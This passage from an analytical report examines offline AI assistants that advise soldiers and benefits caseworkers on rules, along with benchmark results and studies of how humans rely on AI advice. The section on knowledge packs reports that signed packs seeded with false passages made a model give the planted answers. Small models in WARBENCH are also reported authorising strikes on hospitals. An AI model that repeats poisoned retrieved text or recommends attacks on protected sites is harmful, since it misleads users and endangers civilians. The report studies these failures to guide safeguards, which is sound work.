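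Developers can choose a model with fewer parameters or store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. If the available values were 0.1 apart, 0.437 would become 0.4. At 4 bits, the 20-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Each rounding error is small, but every answer depends on billions of rounded numbers, and developers can find out how much harm the errors do only by testing the model.

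The device also needs a copy of the rules and the software to search them. Storage is not a problem, since even a long manual takes up far less space than the model.

### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* measured how small model size and quantisation affect compliance with the law of armed conflict. It tested nine models in early 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from wars fought since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Six of the models ran in data centres. The other three, with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, ran on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

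In the published example, rebels hold a six-storey building above the government's only supply road. If the building collapsed, it would fall on the maternity hospital behind it, which shelters more than 800 people. The model plays the government commander and has to write a plan for reopening the road. The test therefore examines which actions the models recommend, without asking them legal questions such as whether shelling the building would be lawful.

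Three military law experts broke the legal principles down into checklists. Three AI models then applied the checklists to each plan, and a majority vote determined whether it complied. The compliance score is the number of compliant decisions divided by the number of points at which a legal constraint applied.

All three AI judges were also among the nine models tested, so they may have favoured their own plans. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71 per cent without them. Errors of that size could change the ranking of the leading models, but they are too small to explain the gap between large and small models.

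The six large models scored between 75.6 and 92.0 per cent. The small ones scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent, so their violation rates were between 61.5 and 69 per cent. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. They identified only 25 to 30 per cent of the constraints that applied, and the researchers believe most violations happened because a model failed to identify the constraint. If so, loading a lawyer's list of questions in advance might help a small model more than a large one.

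Quantisation made the small models much worse:

| Compliance score | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

The losses at 8 bits are surprisingly large, because rounding to 8 bits usually makes little difference on general tests. But these models could barely do the task even at 16 bits, where the tactical quality of their plans averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A garbled plan could fail a legal checklist without recommending anything unlawful, so incoherence may explain part of the drop. Rounding to 4 bits did cut the average time per decision from about 29 seconds to 19.

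Missing information worsened the performance of every model, including those in data centres. When the researchers deleted 40 per cent of a scenario's sentences, the tactical score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and at 60 per cent it fell to 0.52. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the information conflicted. The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification, and tended to rely on whatever remained, such as troop numbers, or to follow one report and ignore the other. The researchers did not publish legal compliance results under these conditions, but a lieutenant describing the grain store in a hurry would also leave out information.

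Reasoning step by step before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five models that could do it. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, rose from 38.5 to 42.4 per cent. The researchers also suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This would add almost no overhead, but they tested the models' built-in reasoning modes, not this instruction.

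A small model may be able to state a rule but still fail to apply it. Mistral 7B, which is about twice the size of the models that scored low in WARBENCH, answered 81 per cent of ARMOR 2025's multiple-choice questions correctly. The low WARBENCH scores are strong evidence against asking a very small model for a plan of attack, but weaker evidence against asking it what a rule says.

### EdgeRunner 20B

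EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes software for running models on laptops and phones, reports a much better result. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*) took a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released for download and trained it further on 1.6 million records, mostly questions and answers drawn from military documents. They say it matches GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world, on military tasks.

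The company wrote four tests: 180 questions on infantry and other combat arms, 446 for combat medics, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. It ran each test at three levels of reasoning effort, for 12 comparisons in all. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

A tie here means only that the difference could be due to chance. On the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's, which counts as a tie because the test is short. On the large general test, which is more informative, EdgeRunner 20B made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort, and about 5 per cent more at low effort. FitzGerald and colleagues published only relative error rates, so readers cannot tell whether the two models were right 60 per cent or 95 per cent of the time.

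The tests also suit the company's own model, EdgeRunner 20B. AI software helped to write three of them, using an adapted version of the process that produced the model's training data. The company removed near-duplicates and three Army officers checked the questions, but the model had still been trained on very similar material. GPT-5 had to answer without the manuals, which an agency would normally give it to search. A human expert wrote the cyber test from scratch, and that test had no clear winner at any level. The questions are secret, although US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them.

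None of the four sample questions the company published is about what the law permits. One is about how artillery can respond to enemy guns while the enemy is jamming communications. The claim of parity is therefore about recalling doctrine, which is closest to answering a lookup question.

Both results could be right. EdgeRunner 20B has about five times as many parameters as the small models in WARBENCH, and its makers trained it on the subject. It answered questions whose answers appear in a document, while the WARBENCH models had to identify a legal problem in a long scenario and plan around it. EdgeRunner 20B also stores much of its network at 4-bit precision, so low precision does not make every model perform badly. At that precision, it would probably have fit on the WARBENCH laptop. Running it through the 136 scenarios would show whether size and training close the gap, but nobody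 has published such a test.

The assistant's speed depends on the laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues assume that a typical answer takes 2,625 tokens (pieces of words), including the reasoning. On a MacBook Air, the underlying model produces 23 tokens per second, so an answer would take almost two minutes. A MacBook Pro would need about 28 seconds.

### Assistants for air operations

Researchers in Brazil have reported two small studies of offline assistants with air force staff. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built one that answers questions using a manual on recognising radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs. They ran it on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and gave it ten multiple-choice questions on the basics. Four trained image analysts took the same test with the manual but without the assistant.

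Three analysts got all ten answers right and the fourth got eight. The four took 26.5 minutes on average. The assistant got eight right in 7.1 minutes. Its score equalled the lowest of the four analysts' scores, although Dantas and colleagues write that it "matches the human score". No analyst used the assistant, so the pilot did not measure whether it would help them. The researchers plan to test that next.

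The assistant was also that fast only when it gave just the letter of the answer. When it had to justify each choice in two to four lines, the test took 20.3 minutes, or about two minutes per question. The model had 14 billion parameters and did not fit into the graphics memory, so the laptop kept moving data back and forth. A model with 8 billion parameters did fit, and gave a letter in about three seconds. But it got only seven answers right, and five when it had to justify them. A soldier who has to check an answer against the rule needs the justification, so the slower times are the relevant ones.

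Dantas (2025), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, tested an assistant called MATE on five questions from one chapter of a 1985 book. Three fighter pilots rated the answers from three small models, and each model averaged between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5. On one question, about the weaknesses of a formation, every pilot gave every model a 3. All the models had received the same passages, so Dantas suspects the search caused the lower scores. The software selected five passages but had room for only about three in full. In an assistant that answers questions about rules, the text cut off could include an exception to the rule.

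### When a small device should answer

A user without a network cannot look up an answer elsewhere, so an offline assistant should decline a question when its documents do not contain the answer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested this in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card that drew roughly 8 watts. Their company sells related software, but they published their code and data and reported several failures.

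Researchers cut a device off from the network, loaded it with 950 passages from Wikipedia articles, and ran three models on it at 4-bit precision. The passages contained the answers to a third of the 300 questions. Another third were about articles not on the device, and the rest were about topics the passages covered without giving the specific answer.

One safeguard made the device decline to answer if even the best passage from the search had a low similarity score. With a threshold that let through about 91 per cent of the answerable questions, it stopped 88 per cent of the questions about absent articles. It stopped only 28 per cent of the questions where the topic was covered but the answer was missing. The grain store question would probably get through too, because a manual has plenty of text about food stores even if none of it settles the case.

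The models also declined some questions by themselves. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, declined 71 per cent of the questions that fell within a covered topic but whose answer was missing. Adding the similarity threshold and a check for empty answers raised this share to 84 per cent. But the threshold also blocked some good answers, and the share of answerable questions that the device got right fell from 75 to 68 per cent. Of the answers it still gave, 24 per cent were wrong. A typical answer took 50 seconds.

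When the model with 3 billion parameters received five passages instead of three, its share of correct answers fell from 75 to 52 per cent, possibly because the extra passages made the relevant text harder to pick out. A developer who adds more of the manual to make sure the exception is included can therefore make the answers less accurate. The exact rates would differ for regulations and for models newer than these three, which came from an older family.

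### How much of the handicap is hardware

Little of the handicap comes from a lack of good downloadable models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares downloadable models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the company that runs them. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

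These models are far too big for a platoon to run. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, these would take up 1,400 gigabytes, as much as the graphics memory of almost 90 WARBENCH laptops. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes. A large headquarters could run such a model on its own servers with no outside connection.

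Models that fit on one top gaming graphics card fall between the two. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, a unit with such a card could now run a model comparable to the best of the first half of 2026 or slightly before. The leading closed models in WARBENCH are from about that time, and they scored between 85 and 92 per cent. Its results for tiny models therefore probably understate how well a model running in a well-equipped vehicle could perform.

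Epoch AI warns that small models are more often tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than that estimate. The card is also made for desktop computers and uses several hundred watts, many times what the Raspberry Pi drew. Most of a platoon's handicap therefore comes from limited memory and power. An army can reduce it by spending more money and carrying more weight, and it should shrink as small models improve.

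### Orders that change after the last update

Better hardware does not help with rules that have changed since the device was last connected. Suppose the platoon's assistant last received an update on Monday morning, when the brigade's order allowed a company commander to approve mortar fire on any building that enemy observers were using. On Tuesday, an aid agency reports that 4,000 people depend on the grain store. The brigade then reserves all decisions about food stores for its own commander, but the new order never reaches the platoon.

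On Wednesday, a lieutenant asks the offline assistant whose approval is needed. The assistant quotes Monday's order exactly and cites the right paragraph, but the answer is wrong because the order is out of date. Checking the citation would only make the answer seem correct. A larger model would do no better with the same documents.

An offline assistant's copy of an order may be out of date. A lieutenant's paper copy would be just as old, but it shows a date at the top of the page, which the assistant's summary may leave out. A fluent answer could also persuade the lieutenant to disregard a half-heard radio message about a change. Late information was also a problem at Kunduz, where the email with the no-strike locations reached the aircraft's computer a day too late.

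Training a model on the rules makes updates harder. EdgeRunner 20B learned its doctrine in training, so it may keep repeating a rule after the document has changed. With retrieval, somebody only has to replace the document. The assistant built by Dantas and colleagues discards saved search results whenever users upload a new manual. Analysts therefore get the latest guidance that somebody has uploaded, although Dantas and colleagues write that they always get the latest authorised guidance.

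Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose delivering rules in "knowledge packs" that contain the documents and a ready-made search index. Headquarters would sign each pack digitally and give it a version number and an expiry date. Preparing 950 passages for search took the Raspberry Pi 29 minutes, but checking a finished pack took less than a hundredth of a second. A unit could therefore load new rules during a brief connection or from a memory stick.

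A device needs to check more than a pack's signature. One that checked only whether a pack was authentic and unaltered accepted six of nine bad packs, including an expired one and an older version presented as an update. A device that also checked version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility rejected all nine. None of these checks can detect false content. When the researchers added false passages about 30 questions to a pack and signed it, the model's correct answers fell from 30 to none, and it gave the planted answer 14 times. An order that headquarters entered incorrectly would pass the same checks.

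A device that is out of contact also cannot detect that a newer pack exists. An expiry date limits the damage, provided the device's clock is right, but somebody has to decide what happens if the date passes while the unit is still cut off. If the assistant shuts down, the lieutenant has no advice, but if it keeps running, it may quote a cancelled order. Different rules could have different expiry dates. The Geneva Conventions hardly ever change, so their text could stay valid for months, while a brigade's order on who may approve a strike might expire after a day. After that, the assistant could still show the order, with its date and a warning that it may have changed.

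## Whether non-experts can tell good advice from bad

A lieutenant whose offline assistant quotes a cancelled order, or a caseworker whose assistant leaves out an exception, has to notice the mistake alone. Any plan that keeps a person in charge of the decision assumes that people can notice such mistakes. In the best experiment so far, American caseworkers mostly could not, but they still answered more questions correctly with an assistant than without one.

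### The caseworker experiment

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help people apply for benefits, but government staff decide the applications.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The researchers chose topics where official audits often find errors. GPT-4 drafted the questions, specialists who had audited SNAP cases for two states revised them, and at least two specialists confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, as in the example of the 67-year-old's taxis.

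Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, had no help. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, which appeared gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had fixed all the suggestions beforehand so that they could set the accuracy of each caseworker's "chatbot" at one of ten levels, from 24 of the 45 questions right (53 per cent) to all 45. The suggestions came from real models, and SNAP specialists helped select the most helpful right ones and the most plausible wrong ones. None of the suggestions quoted or cited the rules.

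This design has a big advantage over testing one particular chatbot, because the results do not go out of date when models improve.

Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent of the questions right, compared with the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing. Caseworkers with assistants averaged 57 per cent when the assistants were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, 73 per cent when they were right 80 to 93 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent when they were right at least 96 per cent of the time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, but the unaided caseworkers were not supposed to look anything up, which is usually the slow part.

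Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, which the averages don't show. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the unaided group got 38 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for those shown a right suggestion and 18.5 per cent for those shown a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75 to 30 per cent, so many caseworkers evidently gave up correct answers they would have reached on their own.

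#### Trust without discrimination

After the test, the caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been right. Their estimates averaged 76 per cent but were almost unrelated to the assistant's actual accuracy. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An agency could therefore learn almost nothing about how good the assistant was from a caseworker's rating of it.

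Caseworkers accepted suggestions at about the same rate whether the assistant was good or bad, and did not become more careful with a bad one as the test went on. The best predictor of whether someone would accept the next suggestion was how often that person had accepted earlier ones. Years of experience made little difference to scores. Caseworkers who thought highly of the assistant scored better, but only because even the worst assistant was right slightly more often than an unaided caseworker, so trusting it improved scores on average.

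Carelessness alone does not explain the caseworkers' mistakes. About 37 per cent failed a difficult attention check in the middle of the test, but those who passed it showed much the same pattern. The caseworkers also had little to guide them, as they apparently got no feedback during the test. Advisers at work seldom get much either, since clients rarely notice a mistaken refusal.

### Break-even accuracy

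Earlier examples assumed an officer who always follows the assistant. The experiment shows what happens when people follow it only some of the time. Let *U* be the share of answers people get right with no suggestion, *C* the share after a correct suggestion and *W* the share after a wrong one. If the assistant is right a share *p* of the time, people who use it will get *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W* right. Break-even accuracy is the value of *p* at which this equals *U*:

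*pC* + (1 − *p*)*W* = *U*, so *p* = (*U* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

For the easy questions, this gives (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81 per cent. The results from Gosciak and colleagues lead to very different figures for different questions:

| Questions | No suggestion (*U*) | After a correct one (*C*) | After a wrong one (*W*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
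| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Even a poor assistant is better than none on hard questions, but one that is right three times out of four does more harm than good on easy questions.

The figure for easy questions is uncertain because it comes from only four questions. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the unaided group did, and only about 16 unaided caseworkers answered a typical question, so some questions will have counted as easy or hard by chance. The true break-even accuracy is probably somewhat below 81 per cent for easy questions and somewhat above 17 per cent for hard ones.

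The four questions that depended on the client's circumstances were more dangerous than their difficulty suggests. One was the question about medical travel, where the answer depends on age and disability. Caseworkers got 33 per cent of the four right without help, 68 per cent after a correct suggestion and 7 per cent after a wrong one. The break-even accuracy, at which suggestions neither help nor hurt overall, is therefore about 43 per cent.

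#### Why better assistants helped less and less

Gosciak and colleagues describe an "AI underreliance plateau", in which caseworkers benefit less from further improvements once their AI assistants are fairly accurate. Average accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points from the weakest group of assistants to the middle one, and caseworkers' scores rose by 16. Accuracy rose by about another 11 points from the middle group to the best, but scores rose by only 3. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions still got just 65 per cent right. The researchers think the cause is a lack of trust, and consider under-reliance a bigger problem than over-reliance if chatbots keep improving.

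A simpler explanation for most of the pattern is that caseworkers adopted the suggestion on about 55 per cent of questions, whether it was right or wrong, and relied on their own knowledge for the rest. If *f* is the share they adopt, then *C* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*U* and *W* = (1 − *f*)*U*, so the gap between *C* and *W* is *f*. In the table, that gap is between 54 and 57 points at every level of difficulty.

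Suppose the caseworkers followed the advice on 55 per cent of questions and used their own judgement on the rest, where they were right 49 per cent of the time. With the best assistants, which were right 98 per cent of the time on average, they would then score 0.55 × 98 + 0.45 × 49, or 76 per cent. The same calculation gives 57 per cent for the weakest assistants and 70 per cent for the middle group. The actual scores were 76, 57 and 73 per cent. So the caseworkers may have kept using their own judgement on almost half of the questions without losing trust in the better assistants. They lose more correct answers this way when the advice they pass over is nearly always right.

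Putting these expressions for *C* and *W* into the formula gives *p* = *U*, so for people who cannot tell good suggestions from bad, break-even accuracy equals their accuracy without help. The observed break-even values of 81, 56 and 17 per cent are close to the scores without help of 75, 54 and 22 per cent.

If this is right, urging staff to trust the assistant more would raise their scores when it is more accurate than they are and lower them when it is less accurate, but would not help them notice its mistakes. The caseworkers seem to have relied on the suggestions as heavily for questions they could have answered themselves as for those they could not.

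#### Using the figure

To use break-even accuracy, an agency needs to measure how often the assistant is right and how often its staff are right without it, both on the same kind of question. An average across all kinds of question can mislead. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76 per cent when the researchers removed the answer options. A score of 76 per cent is below the break-even accuracy for easy questions, but the chatbot probably does better than its average on those.

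The caseworkers' unaided score of 49 per cent also reflects the researchers' request that they not consult anything. Normally, 45 per cent of them use Google more than once a day, and others telephone or email someone. With those resources they would have scored higher, which would have raised the baseline for judging the assistant. This supports the objection that a guess is seldom the only alternative. However, a comparison with people who can consult nothing is realistic for a platoon without a network.

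### When the unaided person would have waited

The formula counts every mistake as equally bad, which is acceptable for a test. In practice, though, people who are unsure often wait until they can ask someone, and an assistant may persuade them to act instead.

Suppose lieutenants out of contact face 100 decisions about whether to fire on a building. An attack would be lawful in 70 cases and unlawful in 30. Without an assistant, the lieutenants always wait, which is right only in the 30 unlawful cases, so *U* is 30 per cent. They then get an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time in both kinds of case, far above the break-even accuracy of 30 per cent. They always follow it, and their share of right decisions rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

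The earlier example counted one unit of harm for a needless wait and ten for an unlawful attack. On those figures, always waiting causes 70 units of harm. With the assistant, the lieutenants wait needlessly in 14 cases (20 per cent of 70) and attack unlawfully in 6 (20 per cent of 30). The total harm is 14 + 60, or 74 units, which is slightly worse than always waiting even though the lieutenants make 50 more right decisions.

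The break-even accuracy in this case is about 81 per cent, found by solving (1 − *p*)(70 × 1 + 30 × 10) = 70 for *p*. It rises to about 96 per cent if an unlawful attack is 50 times as bad as a needless wait, rather than 10 times.

The harm done by waiting matters just as much. If the observers on the roof are directing fire at the platoon, a needless wait may kill as many people as an unlawful attack. When the two do equal harm, the break-even accuracy falls back to 30 per cent. Supporters and opponents of rule assistants can therefore agree on every accuracy figure and still disagree about whether to issue the assistants, because they expect different outcomes for a unit that waits.

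An agency also needs to know whether the assistant tends to approve unlawful attacks or reject lawful ones. If approving an unlawful attack is counted as ten times as harmful as rejecting a lawful one, an assistant that approves 80 per cent of lawful attacks reduces harm only if it approves fewer than about 19 per cent of unlawful ones. For a more hesitant assistant that approves 40 per cent of lawful attacks, the limit is about 9 per cent.

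Something similar can happen in a benefits office. A caseworker who is unsure whether a student qualifies for SNAP might normally ask a supervisor the next day. But if the screen shows a confident wrong answer, the caseworker may tell the student not to apply, and without an application, no supervisor will review the case. The experiment could not detect this effect because it scored answers only as right or wrong.

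### What caseworkers did with the real chatbot

In the experiment, a suggestion came with every question, but people in an office have to decide to ask for one. Nava, a company that builds digital services for government, tried its chatbot with 61 caseworkers from six organisations in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks. The chatbot searched a set of vetted sources, linked its answers to them, and was designed to say that it did not know when a question was outside its scope.

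Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65 per cent of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. These users sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over the 14 weeks and varied between sites. It was highest where staff took an active part in training and supported one another, and where they saw many new clients quickly rather than following a few over a long time.

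Forty per cent of survey respondents were keen to recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Its "net promoter score", the percentage of these enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was 11, so about 29 per cent were critics.

Some caseworkers had sensible reasons for not using the chatbot. According to Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), they feared passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. The chatbot could not list local shelters or hotlines, and some staff preferred to check official websites themselves. Others checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed.

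More worryingly, some caseworkers did not consult the assistant because they felt they already knew the answer. They would often have been right, and the client may have needed only a phone number. But a caseworker who has forgotten an exception feels just as certain, and even an accurate assistant cannot help with that if it waits to be asked.

Chen and colleagues say the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40 per cent. That figure seems to come from the experiment, not the pilot. Caseworkers in the experiment averaged 70 per cent with suggestions and 49 per cent without them, a gain of 21 percentage points, or a little over 40 per cent of the starting score. The gain is for people who saw a suggestion for every question, so someone who asks once a week would gain much less. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* says the tool also reduced the effort of learning the rules,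 but Chen and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive because the groups were small and fewer people answered the final survey.

User satisfaction does not establish that an AI tool helps, either. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. The tool drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, which is close to what many lawyers want from a legal chatbot. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in old case files. But officials who used the tool did no better and worked no faster than colleagues in the same trial who wrote the questions themselves. A staff survey or a comparison with old case files alone would have wrongly suggested that the tool improved their work.

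These officials were specialists, so they may have had less to gain than newcomers. The tool may also have made their work more uniform. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about reading much into the enthusiasm for GenAI.mil or its user counts.

### Over-reliance in military settings

People have died in war both when operators relied on faulty automation and when they rejected correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which three people died. Faults in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to both, and the operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly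 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

#### Nine thousand civilians

Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, after participants answered, an AI system or a human analyst offered an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

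With other factors held constant, willingness to switch after AI advice was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with a moderate background in AI. It was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have.

Half of the advice was right, so switching could improve an answer. Better evidence of how well people judged the advice comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Of their switches between right and wrong answers, only about half were improvements among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most. Some knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, at least when they can look at the picture again.

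The participants were not soldiers, and most could hardly do the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while guessing would give 2.5. People who do this poorly at a task have good reason to listen to anyone who claims to know better.

#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they found that the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. The civilians did so about 18 per cent of the time.

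The researchers think military training and teaching about AI may explain this encouraging result, but they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a large difference.

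The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the cadets were responding to a description that did not indicate whether the advice was right. If soldiers trust an assistant because of what they hear about its testing, their safety depends on how honest that description is.

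The researchers also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate under-reliance, because they seem to count everyone who kept their first answer after right advice, including people whose first answer was already right. The cadets had about 516 easier rounds with AI advice, so the advice was right in roughly 258 of them, and they kept their answer in 229. Given their practice scores, their first answer was probably already right in most of those 229.

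#### Time pressure

A lieutenant under fire has less time to doubt an answer than a caseworker does. Horowitz and Kahn expect time limits to increase over-reliance and regard this as well established by earlier research. Their own experiment cannot confirm it, because the harder rounds had both a shorter time limit (7 seconds instead of 10) and pictures that hid more of the aircraft. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but either the time limit or the pictures could have caused the increase. Showing the same pictures with different time limits would separate the two effects.

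Long experience with a good system may have an effect similar to haste. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people over-relied more often on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. The caseworkers did not behave this way, perhaps because 45 questions without feedback are too few to build confidence. A soldier who has used an assistant successfully for six months might check it less than the caseworkers did.

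### From the benefits office to combat

The caseworkers' figures do not apply directly to a platoon, because the caseworkers had no enemy and no time limit, and each question had an agreed answer among the options. They also saw the suggestion together with the question, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing it. That may be one reason the cadets followed wrong advice less often.

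The method for working out where an assistant would help still applies. Soldiers train repeatedly on the main prohibitions, such as those on attacking civilians or mistreating prisoners. Their unaided answers on these are probably good, so an assistant would have to be very accurate to improve them, and a wrong suggestion can do the most damage. Soldiers know much less about rarely used rules, such as the special protection of food stores, so even an imperfect assistant could improve their answers. An army could limit an assistant to these rarely used rules, although someone would first have to find out what lieutenants know without it.

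The limits of the equipment make this problem more pressing. When researchers loaded Wikipedia articles onto a card-sized computer, about 76 per cent of the answers it gave were right. If soldiers responded to advice as the caseworkers did, a device this accurate would help them with medium and hard questions but harm them on easy ones. The tiny models that scored below 40 per cent in *WARBENCH* would fail on medium questions too, assuming they answered questions about rules as badly as they planned attacks.

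Non-experts probably can't judge the quality of advice here either, because that inability does not depend on the subject. A lieutenant who knows little about food stores has no more basis for doubting a fluent answer about them than a caseworker has for doubting one about deductions. The cadets' results are somewhat encouraging for tasks where people can see the evidence themselves. But in the grain store case, the lieutenant can see the observers on the roof, not how many people eat the grain or what the brigade ordered on Tuesday.

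Rank could make over-reliance worse, an effect neither experiment measured. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, bad decisions will follow even when no individual is biased. In his memo, Hegseth told staff to use GenAI.mil every day. He did not tell them to believe its answers, but a junior officer may find it easier to defend a mistake that came from the official assistant than one made after ignoring it.

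The formula can't be applied to the grain store, because it depends on the share of answers that are right, and lawyers may not agree on which answer is right. Estimates of break-even accuracy apply only to questions with an agreed answer, and the questions a cut-off unit most needs help with often don't have one.

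## How advice can be checked when no expert is at hand

If users cannot tell whether an answer is right, someone or something else has to check it. The most thorough method is to have an expert elsewhere read every answer before anyone uses it. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that advises people in England and Wales on benefits, debt and similar problems, set up its assistant Caddy to work this way.

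### Live review by a supervisor

Trainee advisers at Citizens Advice used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard for them, and as demand grew the supervisors could not keep up. Caddy lets the supervisor check an answer instead of researching and writing one. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the steps:

1. The adviser types a question about a client's case into the office's work software.
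2. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and approves or rejects it.
4. The adviser explains the approved answer to the client.

According to *Introducing Caddy*, a guide to the software, advisers never see a rejected draft, only the supervisor's comments on it. This precaution is sensible because wrong suggestions led many of the Los Angeles caseworkers to abandon their own correct answers.

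The British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helped to develop Caddy, a customer service AI assistant that first went to six local offices. *Caddy*, a government summary, reports early results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors could pass on 80 per cent of Caddy's answers without changes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

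Users' confidence in an assistant is weak evidence that its advice is right, since the caseworkers' opinion of theirs was almost unrelated to how good it was. The 80 per cent figure is more useful, but it measures how often supervisors approved the answers. Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers, although supervisors may approve a mistake when hurried or rewrite a correct answer to make it clearer. A second specialist would have to check a sample of the approved answers to estimate how many were right.

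The comparison with the control group may also be less reliable than it looks. The incubator admits in *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) that people in its control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool on trial, which it does not name. Such borrowing makes a useful tool look less useful than it is.

A checked answer came back in about four minutes. Stanford Law School puts the earlier response time at ten minutes, while Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. These are different measurements, but four minutes is short enough for a client waiting on the line.

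#### From every answer to "when needed"

Live review still takes a supervisor's time for every question. During the pilot, some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began exploring this for experienced staff. In March 2025, SCVO's *Building Caddy* called the supervisor "a crucial safeguard" but said the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct.

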